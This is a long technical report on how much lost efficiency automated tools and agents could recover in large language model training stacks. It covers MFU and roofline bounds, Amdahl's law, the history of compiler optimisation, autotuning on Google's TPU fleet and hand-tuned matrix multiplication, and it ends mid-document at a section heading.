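# How much efficiency automated engineering could recover in large-model training stacks

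## What a training stack is and how its efficiency is measured

A training stack is all the software between a neural network's definition and the chips that train it. From top to bottom, it consists of the model code, a framework, a compiler, the small programs (kernels) that do the arithmetic, the routines that move data between chips, and the scheduler that runs the cluster. Large language models train on hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Manufacturers publish each chip's peak rate of arithmetic, but training runs fall well short of it. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed a collection of large clusters at the chip maker NVIDIA. They found that training jobs averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, though only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure. They regard 35 to 50%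 as healthy.

Engineers have long recovered parts of this loss by hand. Software now does some of this work, either by searching through settings and program variants or by using agents, which are language models that edit code, run it, read the results and try again. How much this automation could recover depends on where the loss arises and which upper limit on efficiency is used to measure it.

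### One training step, from the model code down

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. The step runs a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), forward through the model's layers to predict each next token. It then works backward through the same layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. An optimiser uses these contributions, called gradients, to adjust the parameters.

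The model code describes all this as operations on large arrays of numbers. A framework such as PyTorch turns the description into a sequence of operations, derives the backward pass and manages memory. Most of the framework runs on an ordinary processor, the host, which queues work for the GPU, so GPU time is wasted when the GPU has to wait for the host. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mixture-of-experts models, which store many subnetworks ("experts") and send each token through only a few. The older code copied the number of tokens bound for each expert to the host, which needed the counts to size the next matrix multiplications. The new code removes the wait by keeping the counts on the GPU. Some waste at this level has much simpler causes. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256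 GPUs that ran slowly because somebody had left a debugging flag in the shared code; removing it raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

Limited memory can also slow training. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit in memory. The usual remedy is recomputation, which means discarding the results and calculating them again when they are needed. In a controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block of the model removed nearly two thirds of this stored data and reduced throughput by about a fifth.

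The compiler rewrites the framework's sequence of operations before the GPU runs it. Its most useful rewrite is fusion, which combines operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of being written to the GPU's main memory and read back. PyTorch's *Maximizing Training Throughput Using PyTorch FSDP and Torch.compile* reports that adding the compiler took a 7-billion-parameter model from 57% to 68% of peak, making training about a fifth faster on the same chips.

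Kernels come next, each running one operation (or one fused group of operations) on the chip. The most important operation is general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. A kernel can waste time by splitting its matrices into poorly sized pieces, by fetching data too late, or by running so briefly that its startup time matters.

GPUs have to communicate during training because a large model doesn't fit on one GPU and would take too long to train there. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch, and then adds its gradients to the other GPUs' gradients. Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, give the traffic for the usual ring algorithm as 2(N−1)/N times the size of the data, for each of N devices. For 8 billion gradients of two bytes each, that is almost 32 gigabytes per GPU at every step.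 Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs and requires communication inside every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so later GPUs are idle until the first portion of the batch reaches them, and earlier GPUs are idle while the last portion finishes. In the simplest schedule, with eight stages and 32 portions, each GPU is idle for 7 of every 39 time slots.

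An obvious response is to communicate and compute at the same time, but this helps less than one would hope because the two compete for the same chip. Tao and colleagues found that the slowdown in the concurrent kernels can exceed the time the overlap saves.

The layers of the stack also interact. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 65B trained fastest with its matrices split two ways and its layers split into eight stages. An even four-by-four split was slower, although earlier work had favoured even splits. They attributed the difference to newer kernels, which changed the balance between speed and memory. An improvement at one level of the stack can therefore make the previous best setting at another level wrong, so a person or an automated system has to tune it again.

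The cluster scheduler, at the bottom of the stack, assigns machines to the job and restarts it after failures. Time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work reduces goodput, the share of a run's wall-clock time that advances training. A headline figure can easily omit this loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of peak for pretraining in steady state, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

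### Model FLOPs utilisation

The percentages above are all values of one measure, model FLOPs utilisation or MFU. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. MFU compares the arithmetic that the model needs with the arithmetic that the chips could have done:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) / (peak FLOPs per second)

The FLOPs per token follow from the model's design. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it computes gradients for both the inputs and the weights of every matrix. That gives 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its sequence, adds work that involves no parameters and grows with the length of the sequence. Hagemann and colleagues use the standard formula:

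FLOPs per token = 6N + 12LHQT

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the sequence length.

Meta reported that LLaMA 65B trained at about 380 tokens per second on each A100 GPU, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second (312 TFLOP/s). The model has 65 billion parameters and 80 layers, H times Q is 8,192, and T is 2,048. The first term is therefore 390 billion FLOPs per token and the attention term is about 16 billion, for a total of about 406 billion. At 380 tokens per second, each GPU performed 154 TFLOP/s, which is 49.5% of its peak, so the MFU was 49.5%.

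Attention accounts for only 4% of the arithmetic in that example, and some reports leave it out of the count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* omits it because it made up about 2% of the total. The report also counts only the parameters that are active for each token, which is necessary for a mixture-of-experts model. In small models, attention is too large to ignore. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts it at 18.8% of the arithmetic in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5% in one with 130 million, both with sequences of 4,096 tokens.

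MFU is useful here because, with the model and the chips fixed, it rises only when the system processes more tokens per second. Other measures of utilisation lack this property. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the GPU utilisation shown by monitoring tools can stay high while MFU drops. This happens because a chip that is mostly moving data still registers as busy. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) is closer to MFU because it also divides the rate of arithmetic by the chip's peak rate, but it counts every operation the chip executes, including recomputed ones.

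MFU and HFU can differ widely. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) compares two ways of training a model with a trillion parameters. A step took 94.4 seconds with full recomputation. It took 71.5 seconds, about a quarter less, with a method that recomputes only the parts that take little compute and divides some leftover work among the GPUs. The faster method had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. Full recomputation did the same useful work in more time, so its MFU works out to about 43%. It also ran an extra forward pass, which adds roughly a third more arithmetic, so its HFU works out to about 57%, nearly the same as the faster method's despite the longer step.

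MFU is accurate only if the FLOP count used to calculate it is accurate. Pedersen and colleagues checked reported values against hardware counters and found a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, which seemed to be among the best in the fleet. Megatron-LM, the training framework, had calculated the FLOP count as if the model's experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, when they actually worked on vectors of 512. The corrected MFU was 18%. MFU comparisons between different models are therefore somewhat suspect, and comparing step times on the same model and chips is much safer.

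### The roofline and the speed-of-light bound

MFU measures everything against peak arithmetic, but some operations could never come near that peak. The roofline model explains why. A chip does arithmetic at some maximum rate and moves data to and from its main memory at another. An operation has to do both. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the slower one sets the time. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, write the resulting lower limit, the speed-of-light bound, as:

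shortest time = max(FLOPs / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

An operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it performs per byte it moves. A chip's ridge point is its arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. An operation is compute-bound if its intensity is above the ridge point and memory-bound if it is below. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the limit rises up to the ridge point and is flat beyond it.

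NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 FLOPs per byte. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOPs. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes at two bytes per number, so the intensity is n/3 FLOPs per byte, and the multiplication is compute-bound once n exceeds about 900. For n = 8,192, the arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.12, so the speed-of-light bound is 1.11 milliseconds. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports a measured time of 1.68 milliseconds for PyTorch's standard routine on this multiplication, which leaves headroom of a factor of 1.5.

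Softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions, is by contrast memory-bound, because it does only a few FLOPs per number. For an array of the same size, reading and writing the data takes at least 80 microseconds, and the standard routine took 270. The headroom is a factor of 3.4, and it does not depend on peak arithmetic speed.

The bound depends on what one treats as a single operation. Huang and colleagues give the example of two small matrix multiplications, where the second uses the result of the first. Run separately, the pair moves 2.03 megabytes and takes at least 1.00 microsecond, limited by memory. Fused, the pair needs the same arithmetic but moves only 0.99 megabytes, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the bound falls to 0.82 microseconds. A kernel that takes 1.00 microsecond matches the first bound but is still slower than the second allows, so any claim about headroom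 should state which bound it uses.

### Why real runs stay below the ceiling

The H100's power and temperature limits account for some of the shortfall. Pedersen and colleagues calculate the chip's peak of 989 TFLOP/s by multiplying 132 processing units by 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle and 1,830 million cycles per second. But the chip slows its clock to stay within its limits. During a long run of large matrix multiplications, they measured an average of 1,352 million cycles per second, 74% of the nominal clock. At that speed, even a flawless kernel would reach only about 730 TFLOP/s.

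The standard routine in Jaber and Jaber's test ran at 655 TFLOP/s, which is 66% of the published peak but would be about 90% of what the chip could deliver if the same clock applied. The second percentage is only indicative because the two measurements come from different machines and matrix sizes. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent headroom in large matrix multiplications is out of reach for both human and automated programmers. Tao and colleagues likewise found that very large multiplications on a newer chip, the B300, hit a power limit. Memory-bound kernels are mostly unaffected. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that compute-bound kernels speed up and slow down with the clock, unlike memory-bound ones.

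Small matrices run inefficiently because they fall below the ridge point, as the n/3 formula shows, and because they fit badly into the fixed-size tiles that a kernel works on. If a tile covers 128 rows and the matrix has 130, the kernel pads the second tile with zeros and does the arithmetic for 256 rows. Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra work at more than 50% in some cases with fewer than 512 rows. With 4,096 rows or more, and dimensions that are multiples of 128, it averaged 2 to 3%. Small matrices are more common than the size of today's models suggests, because splitting a model across more GPUs, or its tokens across more experts, cuts the matrices into smaller pieces.

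The roofline of a single chip leaves out communication between chips. One can include it by adding a third term, bytes sent divided by the bandwidth of the links between chips. The bound for a whole step then depends on the parallel layout, which engineers can change, unlike the power limit.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a step helps only as much as that part matters. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole:

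speedup = 1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

Suppose a kernel takes 60% of the time in a training step and someone makes it 1.5 times faster. The kernel now takes 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 of the original step time and the rest still takes 0.4, so the step takes 0.8 of its original time, an overall speedup of 1.25. For a kernel that takes 5% of the time, the same improvement gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.95 + 0.033), or 1.017. (Jaber and Jaber use both examples but print 1.03 for the second, which appears to be a mistake.) Even an infinitely fast replacement for the small kernel would give an overall speedup of only 1.05.

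Repeated improvements to the same kernel also yield smaller gains. After the first improvement, the large kernel takes half of the remaining step time rather than 60%, so making it 1.5 times faster again speeds up the step by a factor of 1.2.

The fraction f is a share of running time, so it cannot be inferred from a FLOP count. Pedersen and colleagues cite a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of the arithmetic in a transformer layer, the building block of these models, but Jaber and Jaber put its typical share of GPU time at 60 to 80%. If both figures are roughly right, a fifth or more of GPU time goes to operations that do almost none of the arithmetic, largely memory-bound ones such as softmax and normalisation. These have more room for improvement than matrix multiplication, but by Amdahl's law their share of the time limits the overall speedup. A kernel that overlaps with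 slower communication is an even worse target, because speeding it up may not shorten the training step at all.

### What counts as efficiency

An efficiency gain here means training the same model on the same data faster, with equivalent results. A reasonable standard for equivalence is that the training loss (the model's prediction error) should differ no more than it would between two runs with different random seeds. Requiring identical results would be too strict, because a new kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, which changes the floating-point rounding, so two correct versions will give slightly different results.

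New architectures, new optimisers and better data fall outside this boundary. They can make training far cheaper, but they change what the chips compute, so researchers count them as algorithmic progress. Batch size is a less obvious case. Splitting a given batch differently among GPUs is engineering. Enlarging the batch also keeps the chips busier, but it changes how the model learns, and Tao and colleagues found that even a standard rule for adjusting the learning rate to a larger batch needed correction.

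Lowering number precision is a borderline case of an engineering change. It leaves the model, the data and the optimiser the same, but it rounds the inputs to multiplications more coarsely, which can affect the trained model. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, in a format called BF16, for its large multiplications, and recent chips multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers several times faster. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. The 16-bit version processed 18,800 tokens per second on each GPU. The 4-bit version processed 37,200, nearly twice as many, but its final training loss was 2.11% higher. Another version, which kept the last four blocks of the model in 16 bits, was 1.44 times as fast as the 16-bit version, and its final loss was 0.87% higher.

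Whether such results are "equivalent" depends on the test. In a single-author preprint, Hu also found that the recipes ranked differently on downstream tasks than on training loss. Some of the time saved might be spent on extra training to close the gap in loss, but the comparison does not show how much.

Changing precision can also distort MFU. Hu's 4-bit run has an MFU of 86.3%, but the figure is that high because its denominator is the 16-bit peak. Pedersen and colleagues put the 4-bit peak of NVIDIA's GB200 at four times its 16-bit peak. At that ratio, the same throughput would be about 22% of the 4-bit peak. By this measure, the run uses a smaller share of the chip's peak than its 16-bit counterpart, even though it is twice as fast. An estimate of recoverable loss therefore has to compare runs at the same precision and count a change of precision as a separate gain, with its own loss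 of quality.

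## Optimising compilers: how fast their gains came

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rewrites it to run faster without changing what it does. Researchers have worked on these compilers since the 1950s, so they offer one of the longest records of how quickly efficiency engineering produces gains. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting half-seriously proposed a law that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. That is 3.9% a year, at a time when hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

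### Proebsting's law and Scott's test

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) describes a simple experiment, proposed by Proebsting, that compares the running times of benchmark programs compiled with and without optimisations. The ratio of the two times is the whole contribution of optimisation. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about 4 and a research effort of about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings of program speed, so each doubling took 18 years. According to Scott, Proebsting chose both constants to reach 18, to echo the 18 months in Moore's law.

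The law was therefore a provocation about research priorities, though its number was plausible. Hardware designers, at 60% a year, delivered the same factor of 4 in about three years. Proebsting suggested that programming-language researchers might do more good by making programmers productive than by making programs fast. *Yannis's Law*, a web page in the same spirit, claims that programmer productivity doubles every six years, or about 12% a year, and supports the figure with an example from a 1972 paper.

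Scott, at the University of Virginia, ran Proebsting's experiment on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation using SPEC95, a standard set of applications and scientific programs. He took the optimised speeds from the manufacturer's best published scores and compiled the programs himself to get the unoptimised speeds. Optimisation made the eight integer programs 3.3 times faster on average and the nine floating-point programs 8.1 times faster. Counting from 1955, Scott put the annual gains at about 2.8% for the integer programs and 4.9% for the floating-point programs. Counting from the mid-1960s would raise the integer figure only to 3.6%.

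Two programs with ratios near 17 pull up the floating-point average. The median is 5.9, which over 45 years comes to 4.0% a year, almost exactly Proebsting's rate. Scott compiled the unoptimised floating-point programs with GNU Fortran rather than the manufacturer's compiler, so some of the ratio may reflect differences between the two compilers. The integer ratio probably understates the gain from optimisation, because the manufacturer's C compiler did some optimisation even at its lowest setting.

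A bigger problem is that the method gives the total gain but not when it came. If the compilers of the 1970s already delivered most of the factor of 3.3, later research added much less than 2.8% a year.

### Old compilers against new ones

Kapoulkine (2022), in an article also called *On Proebsting's Law*, measured how fast the gains came by running two versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, on the same machine. One was released in April 2010 and the other in August 2020. He used them to compile meshoptimizer, a library that processes 3D models. The law predicts a speedup of about 1.5 times over those ten years. Kapoulkine found that the newer version produced code that ran 10 to 20% faster, but took twice as long to compile it. Across the 12 algorithms he timed at the usual optimisation level, the geometric mean speedup works out to 13%, or about 1.2% a year. Two of the 12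 became slower. He proposed, not very seriously, changing the law's doubling period from 18 years to 50.

Vladimir Makarov's measurements of GCC, another open-source compiler, show a similar pattern. He tested nine releases from 2003 to 2010, about a year apart, on one computer with one benchmark suite. *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor*, a web page that analyses his data, estimates that integer programs gained 0.6% in performance per release in 32-bit code and 1.4% in 64-bit code. For floating-point programs written in C, the estimates are 12% in 32-bit code and 1.4% in 64-bit code. The suite contains only four such programs, however, and the 32-bit estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

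Both tests used code that left little room for improvement. Kapoulkine's library had long been tuned by hand, and GCC's developers had been measuring themselves on SPEC programs for years. Less polished code may benefit more from newer compilers. In a comment on *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?* (2021), the first version of Kapoulkine's article, the compiler researcher Anton Ertl described compiling several variants of one program, from naive to carefully tuned, with GCC releases from 1997 and 2015. The newer release produced clearly faster code for the naive variants but barely faster code for the tuned ones. Some of the compiler's improvement over those 18 years therefore duplicated work that a careful programmer had already done by hand.

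The programming language Racket looks like a counterexample to this. In *Racket performance improvement over 17 years*, samth (2021) timed a program that computes the Mandelbrot set. It took 18.57 seconds in the January 2004 version and 1.18 seconds in a February 2021 build. That is a 15.7-fold speedup, equivalent to doubling in speed every 4.3 years, or improving by about 17.5% a year.

Racket's compiler was young at the earlier date, which probably explains much of the difference. Between the two dates, Racket's developers replaced the whole implementation with one that generates code through Chez Scheme, a compiler that dates from the 1980s. Racket therefore acquired techniques that other languages already had. The size of the gain is consistent with this explanation, since switching optimisation on sped up two of Scott's numerical programs by factors of 16.9 and 17.3. If Racket went from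 poor code to good code in those 17 years, it can't make the same gain again. But this is one benchmark, and weak compilers do worst on numerical loops.

### Searching for better programs

Compiler writers have been trying to automate their own work since at least the 1980s. A normal compiler applies rewriting rules that people wrote, while a superoptimiser searches sequences of machine instructions for the best one that computes the same function as the original code.

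Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on until one matched the original program. Proving matches allowed only about 40 candidates to be checked per second. Running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs eliminated nearly all the wrong ones and raised the rate to 50,000 per second. For the function that returns the sign of a number, the search found a four-instruction program, compared with nine instructions from the C compiler on a Sun workstation and six from clever programmers. These gains are in program length, and Massalin gave no timings. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so programs of 12 instructions took several hours to find. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, brought the technique to GCC.

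STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) present in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gives up on trying everything. It gives each candidate program a cost:

cost = error + estimated running time

STOKE then makes a random change to the program, such as replacing an instruction. If the change lowers the cost, STOKE keeps it. If the change raises the cost from c to c′, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−β(c′ − c)), where β is a constant that sets how strict the search is. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve. The error term in the cost counts wrong output bits on a set of test inputs, so an almost correct program has a lower cost than one that is mostly wrong. At the end, a theorem prover checks the best programs found.

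STOKE produced code for a cryptographic multiplication routine from the OpenSSL library that ran 1.6 times faster than GCC's at its highest standard setting (-O3), and slightly faster than experts' handwritten assembly. GCC had built a 128-bit product from four smaller multiplications, while STOKE found a single instruction that computes it. On most other benchmarks, STOKE only matched GCC and Intel's compiler. It also can't optimise across loops. Its code for traversing a linked list was slower than GCC's because it could not move a memory access out of the loop. This would severely limit its use in a training stack, where kernels such as matrix multiplication consist almost entirely of loops.

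Language models can rewrite programs with loops, but without a proof that the new program is equivalent to the original. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The reward was the measured speedup if the rewritten assembly program passed every test, and zero otherwise. On 200 programs from coding competitions, the average speedup over GCC at -O3 was 1.46, and 95% of the rewrites passed their tests. That average counts failures and slowdowns as a speedup of 1, on the assumption that a user would keep the original. The tests exercised 87% of the programs' branches, so some errors could have gone undetected. The baseline is also less demanding than it sounds because, although GCC is a mature compiler, experts have not usually tuned competition programs for the machine.

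### Better decisions inside the compiler

A less radical approach keeps the compiler's rules and improves its choice of where to apply them. In profile-guided optimisation, engineers record which branches a program takes and which functions it calls most, and the compiler uses this profile to arrange the code. *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AutoFDO takes these profiles from hardware counters on production machines. Post-link optimisers use similar profiles to optimise the finished executable, for example by placing frequently used code together.

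Neither Kapoulkine's test nor Makarov's used such profiles, so both results exclude any gain from the technique. Another commenter on Kapoulkine's article, Todd Lipcon, expected the omission to matter most for large programs such as web browsers. It probably matters little for training, because these tools mainly speed up code on the host processor, and by Amdahl's law this helps only to the extent that the GPU is waiting for the host.

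Learned heuristics go further and replace the rule that makes the decision. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) did this for inlining in LLVM. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, which avoids the call but usually makes the program bigger. In the best case, the learned model produced programs 7% smaller than LLVM's own setting for small code (-Oz). It also kept working on programs outside its training set, and on the training programs after months of changes. The gain is in program size rather than speed.

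### Tuning the compiler on Google's training fleet

Google has the most relevant evidence, because it tunes a compiler for actual training jobs. The compiler, XLA, generates code for Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, chips designed for machine learning). It chooses which operations to fuse, how to lay out arrays in memory and how large to make each kernel's tiles. By default it uses heuristics and cost models, the latter predicting how long a piece of code will take to run.

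CATWILD searches for better compiler settings automatically, much as some numerical libraries do. It profiles jobs across the fleet and spends 12 hours a day tuning the computations that use the most chip time. The search covers about 2^37 (137 billion) combinations of compiler flags, so an algorithm loosely modelled on evolution samples them. Testing each candidate on thousands of chips would be impractical, so CATWILD runs the computation on one TPU with the communication removed, then adds predicted communication times. These predictions had average errors of 2.0% to 4.8% on four kinds of chip. When a user later compiles the same computation, XLA looks up the winning settings and applies them.

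The baseline is XLA with its default settings. Cano and colleagues report average speedups of 5 to 15% from tuning the flags of whole computations, and 10 to 25% from tuning the tile sizes of individual operations. The first range comes mostly from the predictor and the second from direct measurement. Flags still account for about 80% of the chips saved, because of Amdahl's law. The overall saving from faster operations can be small. *TpuGraphs* (2023) reports that daily tuning of tile sizes, in an earlier period, saved about 2% of Google's total TPU time. An earlier version of the tuner, described in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (Ilbeyi, Roune and colleagues, 2021), sped up 150 models by 5% on average and by a factor of 2.4 at best, according to a PLDI (2021) abstract.

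The jobs that CATWILD tunes make up about 70% of the chip time Google spends on training. If all of them ran with the tuned flags and gained 5 to 15%, the saving would be roughly 3 to 9% of that chip time. The true figure is lower because some jobs never run with their tuned settings, but the tuning still saves 8 to 30 times the resources it uses.

The first hour of each search yields 65 to 85% of the eventual speedup. The gains were smaller on two of the four chips compared, mainly because XLA's cost models already suited those chips better. Automation can also improve the cost models. In *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2020) trained one that beat a heavily optimised hand-written model at choosing tile sizes and fusions.

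Most of this is a one-time gain over the defaults, unlike the compounding annual rate in Proebsting's law. Much of the daily work goes into keeping that gain as the compiler, the models and the chips change. Sometimes engineers turn a tuning result into a permanent improvement to the defaults, which leaves less to gain from tuning. Cano's slides for *CATWILD* show two such changes to XLA, one worth 18% and the other a factor of 2.8 on the examples given.

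Numerical error is another limit. Changing the tile size changes the rounding, so CATWILD checks that the outputs stay close to the originals, but this check can miss problems that build up. In one case, a single change of tile size reduced accuracy by 2%, but four such changes together reduced it by 20%. The owners of jobs that use about a fifth of the training chip time have opted out of tuning, mainly because they worry about numerical stability.

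### What the law leaves out

Compilers may have helped most by changing programs and chips, which Proebsting's experiment misses because it holds both fixed. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argued that optimisation research is worthwhile when it lets programmers use convenient high-level features without losing speed. In the Racket experiment, the old program ran 15.7 times faster on the new system, but a version that used newer language features ran about 73 times faster than the 2004 original, without parallelism.

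As *moores law of code optimization* (2015) notes, some optimisations that began in compilers end up in chips, where they count as hardware progress. Chip designers also deliberately leave work to the compiler. A TPU executes bundles of operations that the compiler has chosen in advance, which keeps the chip simpler but makes it dependent on good compilation. Massalin proposed using a superoptimiser to design processors. If the search finds a short substitute for an instruction, the designer can leave that instruction out.

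These are good reasons to think the law understates the value of compilers, though nobody has turned them into an annual rate. They matter less for estimating how much lost efficiency engineers could recover in a training run. There the model and chips are fixed, and the goal is to run the same computation faster, which is close to what Proebsting's experiment measures. The main difference is that training code and its hardware change quickly. Over two years, some of the main chip types in Google's fleet gave way to others. A compiler that is mature on one chip may be immature on its successor, so gains like Racket's, though probably smaller, can recur with each new generation of hardware.

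## Numerical libraries: matrix multiplication and self-tuning code

Unlike a compiler, which has to improve whatever program it receives, a numerical library contains a few operations that thousands of programs share, so experts can justify spending years on each one. They have spent decades optimizing matrix multiplication (GEMM), which takes most of the computing time in training. It was also the first operation for which researchers automated a large part of the experts' work, in the 1990s.

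### From Python to vector instructions

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) used matrix multiplication to show how much speed ordinary software leaves unused. Co-author Tao Schardl teaches a version of the example at MIT. His *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) gives that version's timings for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes 137 billion FLOPs. The computer has 18 processor cores and a peak speed of about 840 billion FLOPs per second, by the formula in *Practical Matrix Multiplication and the Roofline Model* (Xu, 2024).

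| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
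| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

(The slides print 1.4 for divide and conquer, but the times give 2.3.)

Python takes almost six hours because its interpreter works out what each operation means every time it performs one. Java and C compilers translate the loops into machine instructions, and moving from Python to Java and then to C makes the program 18 times faster.

Reordering the loops makes better use of memory. A processor fetches data in lines of 64 bytes, or eight of these numbers, and keeps recently used lines in small, fast memories called caches. C stores a matrix row by row, so a loop that runs down a column uses one number from each line, and the cache often discards the other seven before the loop reaches them. When the innermost loop runs along the rows instead, the program uses all eight. Divide and conquer improves memory use further by repeatedly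 cutting the matrices into quarters until the pieces fit in a cache. Together, the two changes speed up the program by a factor of 15.

The 18 cores contribute a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 11 comes from the compiler's optimisations and from vector instructions, which do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. No single change dominates the total speedup of about 53,000, since language, memory, cores and instructions each contributed a factor of between 11 and 18.

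The final version reaches 42% of peak, so even perfect code could be at most 2.4 times faster. A training stack starts much nearer the bottom of this table than the top because its matrix multiplications already run in libraries written by experts. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* warns in its abstract that software gains will be uneven and have diminishing returns.

The course originally concluded that the final version was competitive with Intel's library, MKL, which took 0.41 seconds. Schardl later found that the test was flawed because each program had multiplied the matrices only once, and the first call is slower than later ones. On repeated calls, MKL takes about 0.30 seconds, or roughly 55% of peak, which makes it about 1.3 times faster than the final version.

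He then moved the code to a newer computer with 48 cores, wider vector instructions and a peak of 4,608 billion FLOPs per second. The old hand-written version ran three times as fast there, taking about 0.12 seconds, but it reached only 25% of peak, a much smaller share than on the old machine. A version rewritten for the new chips took 0.052 seconds, or 58% of peak, against 0.061 seconds for Intel's library. On one 24-core chip, Intel's library was faster, reaching about 73% of that chip's peak against 65% for the rewritten version. The compiler's own vector code reached only 3.6% of peak on the full machine. Hand-tuned code was therefore still about 16 times as fast as compiled code, but only slightly faster than Intel's library, which other experts had tuned by hand, and slower than it on a single chip.

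### How a fast multiplication works

The compiler's code and the expert's differ mostly in how they move data. For n-by-n matrices, the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so a program can fetch each number once and use it many times. But the fastest memories are tiny. The processor does arithmetic on a few dozen registers, which are backed by a level-1 (L1) cache of some tens of kilobytes, a larger and slower L2 cache, and main memory.

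Goto and van de Geijn's *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* describes a way of arranging the work that all current high-performance libraries build on, according to teaching material from UT Austin. To compute C = AB, the program keeps a block of A in the L2 cache, a thin slice of B in the L1 cache and a very small tile of C in the registers, a technique called blocking.

Suppose the block of A has m rows and k columns. For each column of B that passes through, the program reads k numbers of B, reads m numbers of C and writes those m numbers back. In return it does 2mk FLOPs. If many columns share one block of A, the cost of loading the block becomes negligible, and:

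FLOPs per number moved ≈ 2mk / (2m + k)

For AMD's Opteron processor, Goto and van de Geijn chose m = 384 and k = 256, which gives 192 FLOPs per number moved to or from memory. At that ratio, main memory can be far slower than the arithmetic without delaying it. Larger blocks would raise the ratio further, but they would no longer fit in cache.

The inner kernel applies the same idea to the registers. For a four-by-four tile of C, each step loads four numbers from A and four from B, then does 16 multiplications and 16 additions. A plain loop loads two numbers for every multiplication, so the tile cuts the number of loads by a factor of four.

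Before the kernel runs, the program copies the block of A into one continuous stretch of memory, in the order in which the kernel will read it. This copying, called packing, reduces misses in the translation look-aside buffer, a small table where the processor keeps the addresses of recently used memory pages. A block cut from a large matrix is scattered over many pages and can overflow the table. The processor then stops to look up the missing address, and fetching data early can't hide the delay as it can for an ordinary cache miss. Packing takes time proportional to n², which matters little when the matrices are large, because the multiplication's FLOPs grow as n³. On a Pentium 4, packing accounted for almost all of the difference between the speed of the kernel and that of the whole multiplication.

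Goto wrote the inner kernel in assembly language for each kind of processor, though ordinary C was good enough for packing. *Anatomy of High-Performance Many-Threaded Matrix Multiplication*, by Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues, describes BLIS, a later framework that extends this approach and leaves less code to rewrite for each chip.

The results were close to the hardware's limit. On an Alpha 21264 processor, Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, measured Goto's kernel at 1,491 million FLOPs per second. The chip could do two per clock cycle at 833 MHz, or 1,666 million per second, so the kernel reached 89% of peak. (BLAS, the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, is the standard set of routines to which matrix multiplication belongs.)

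### The first self-tuning libraries

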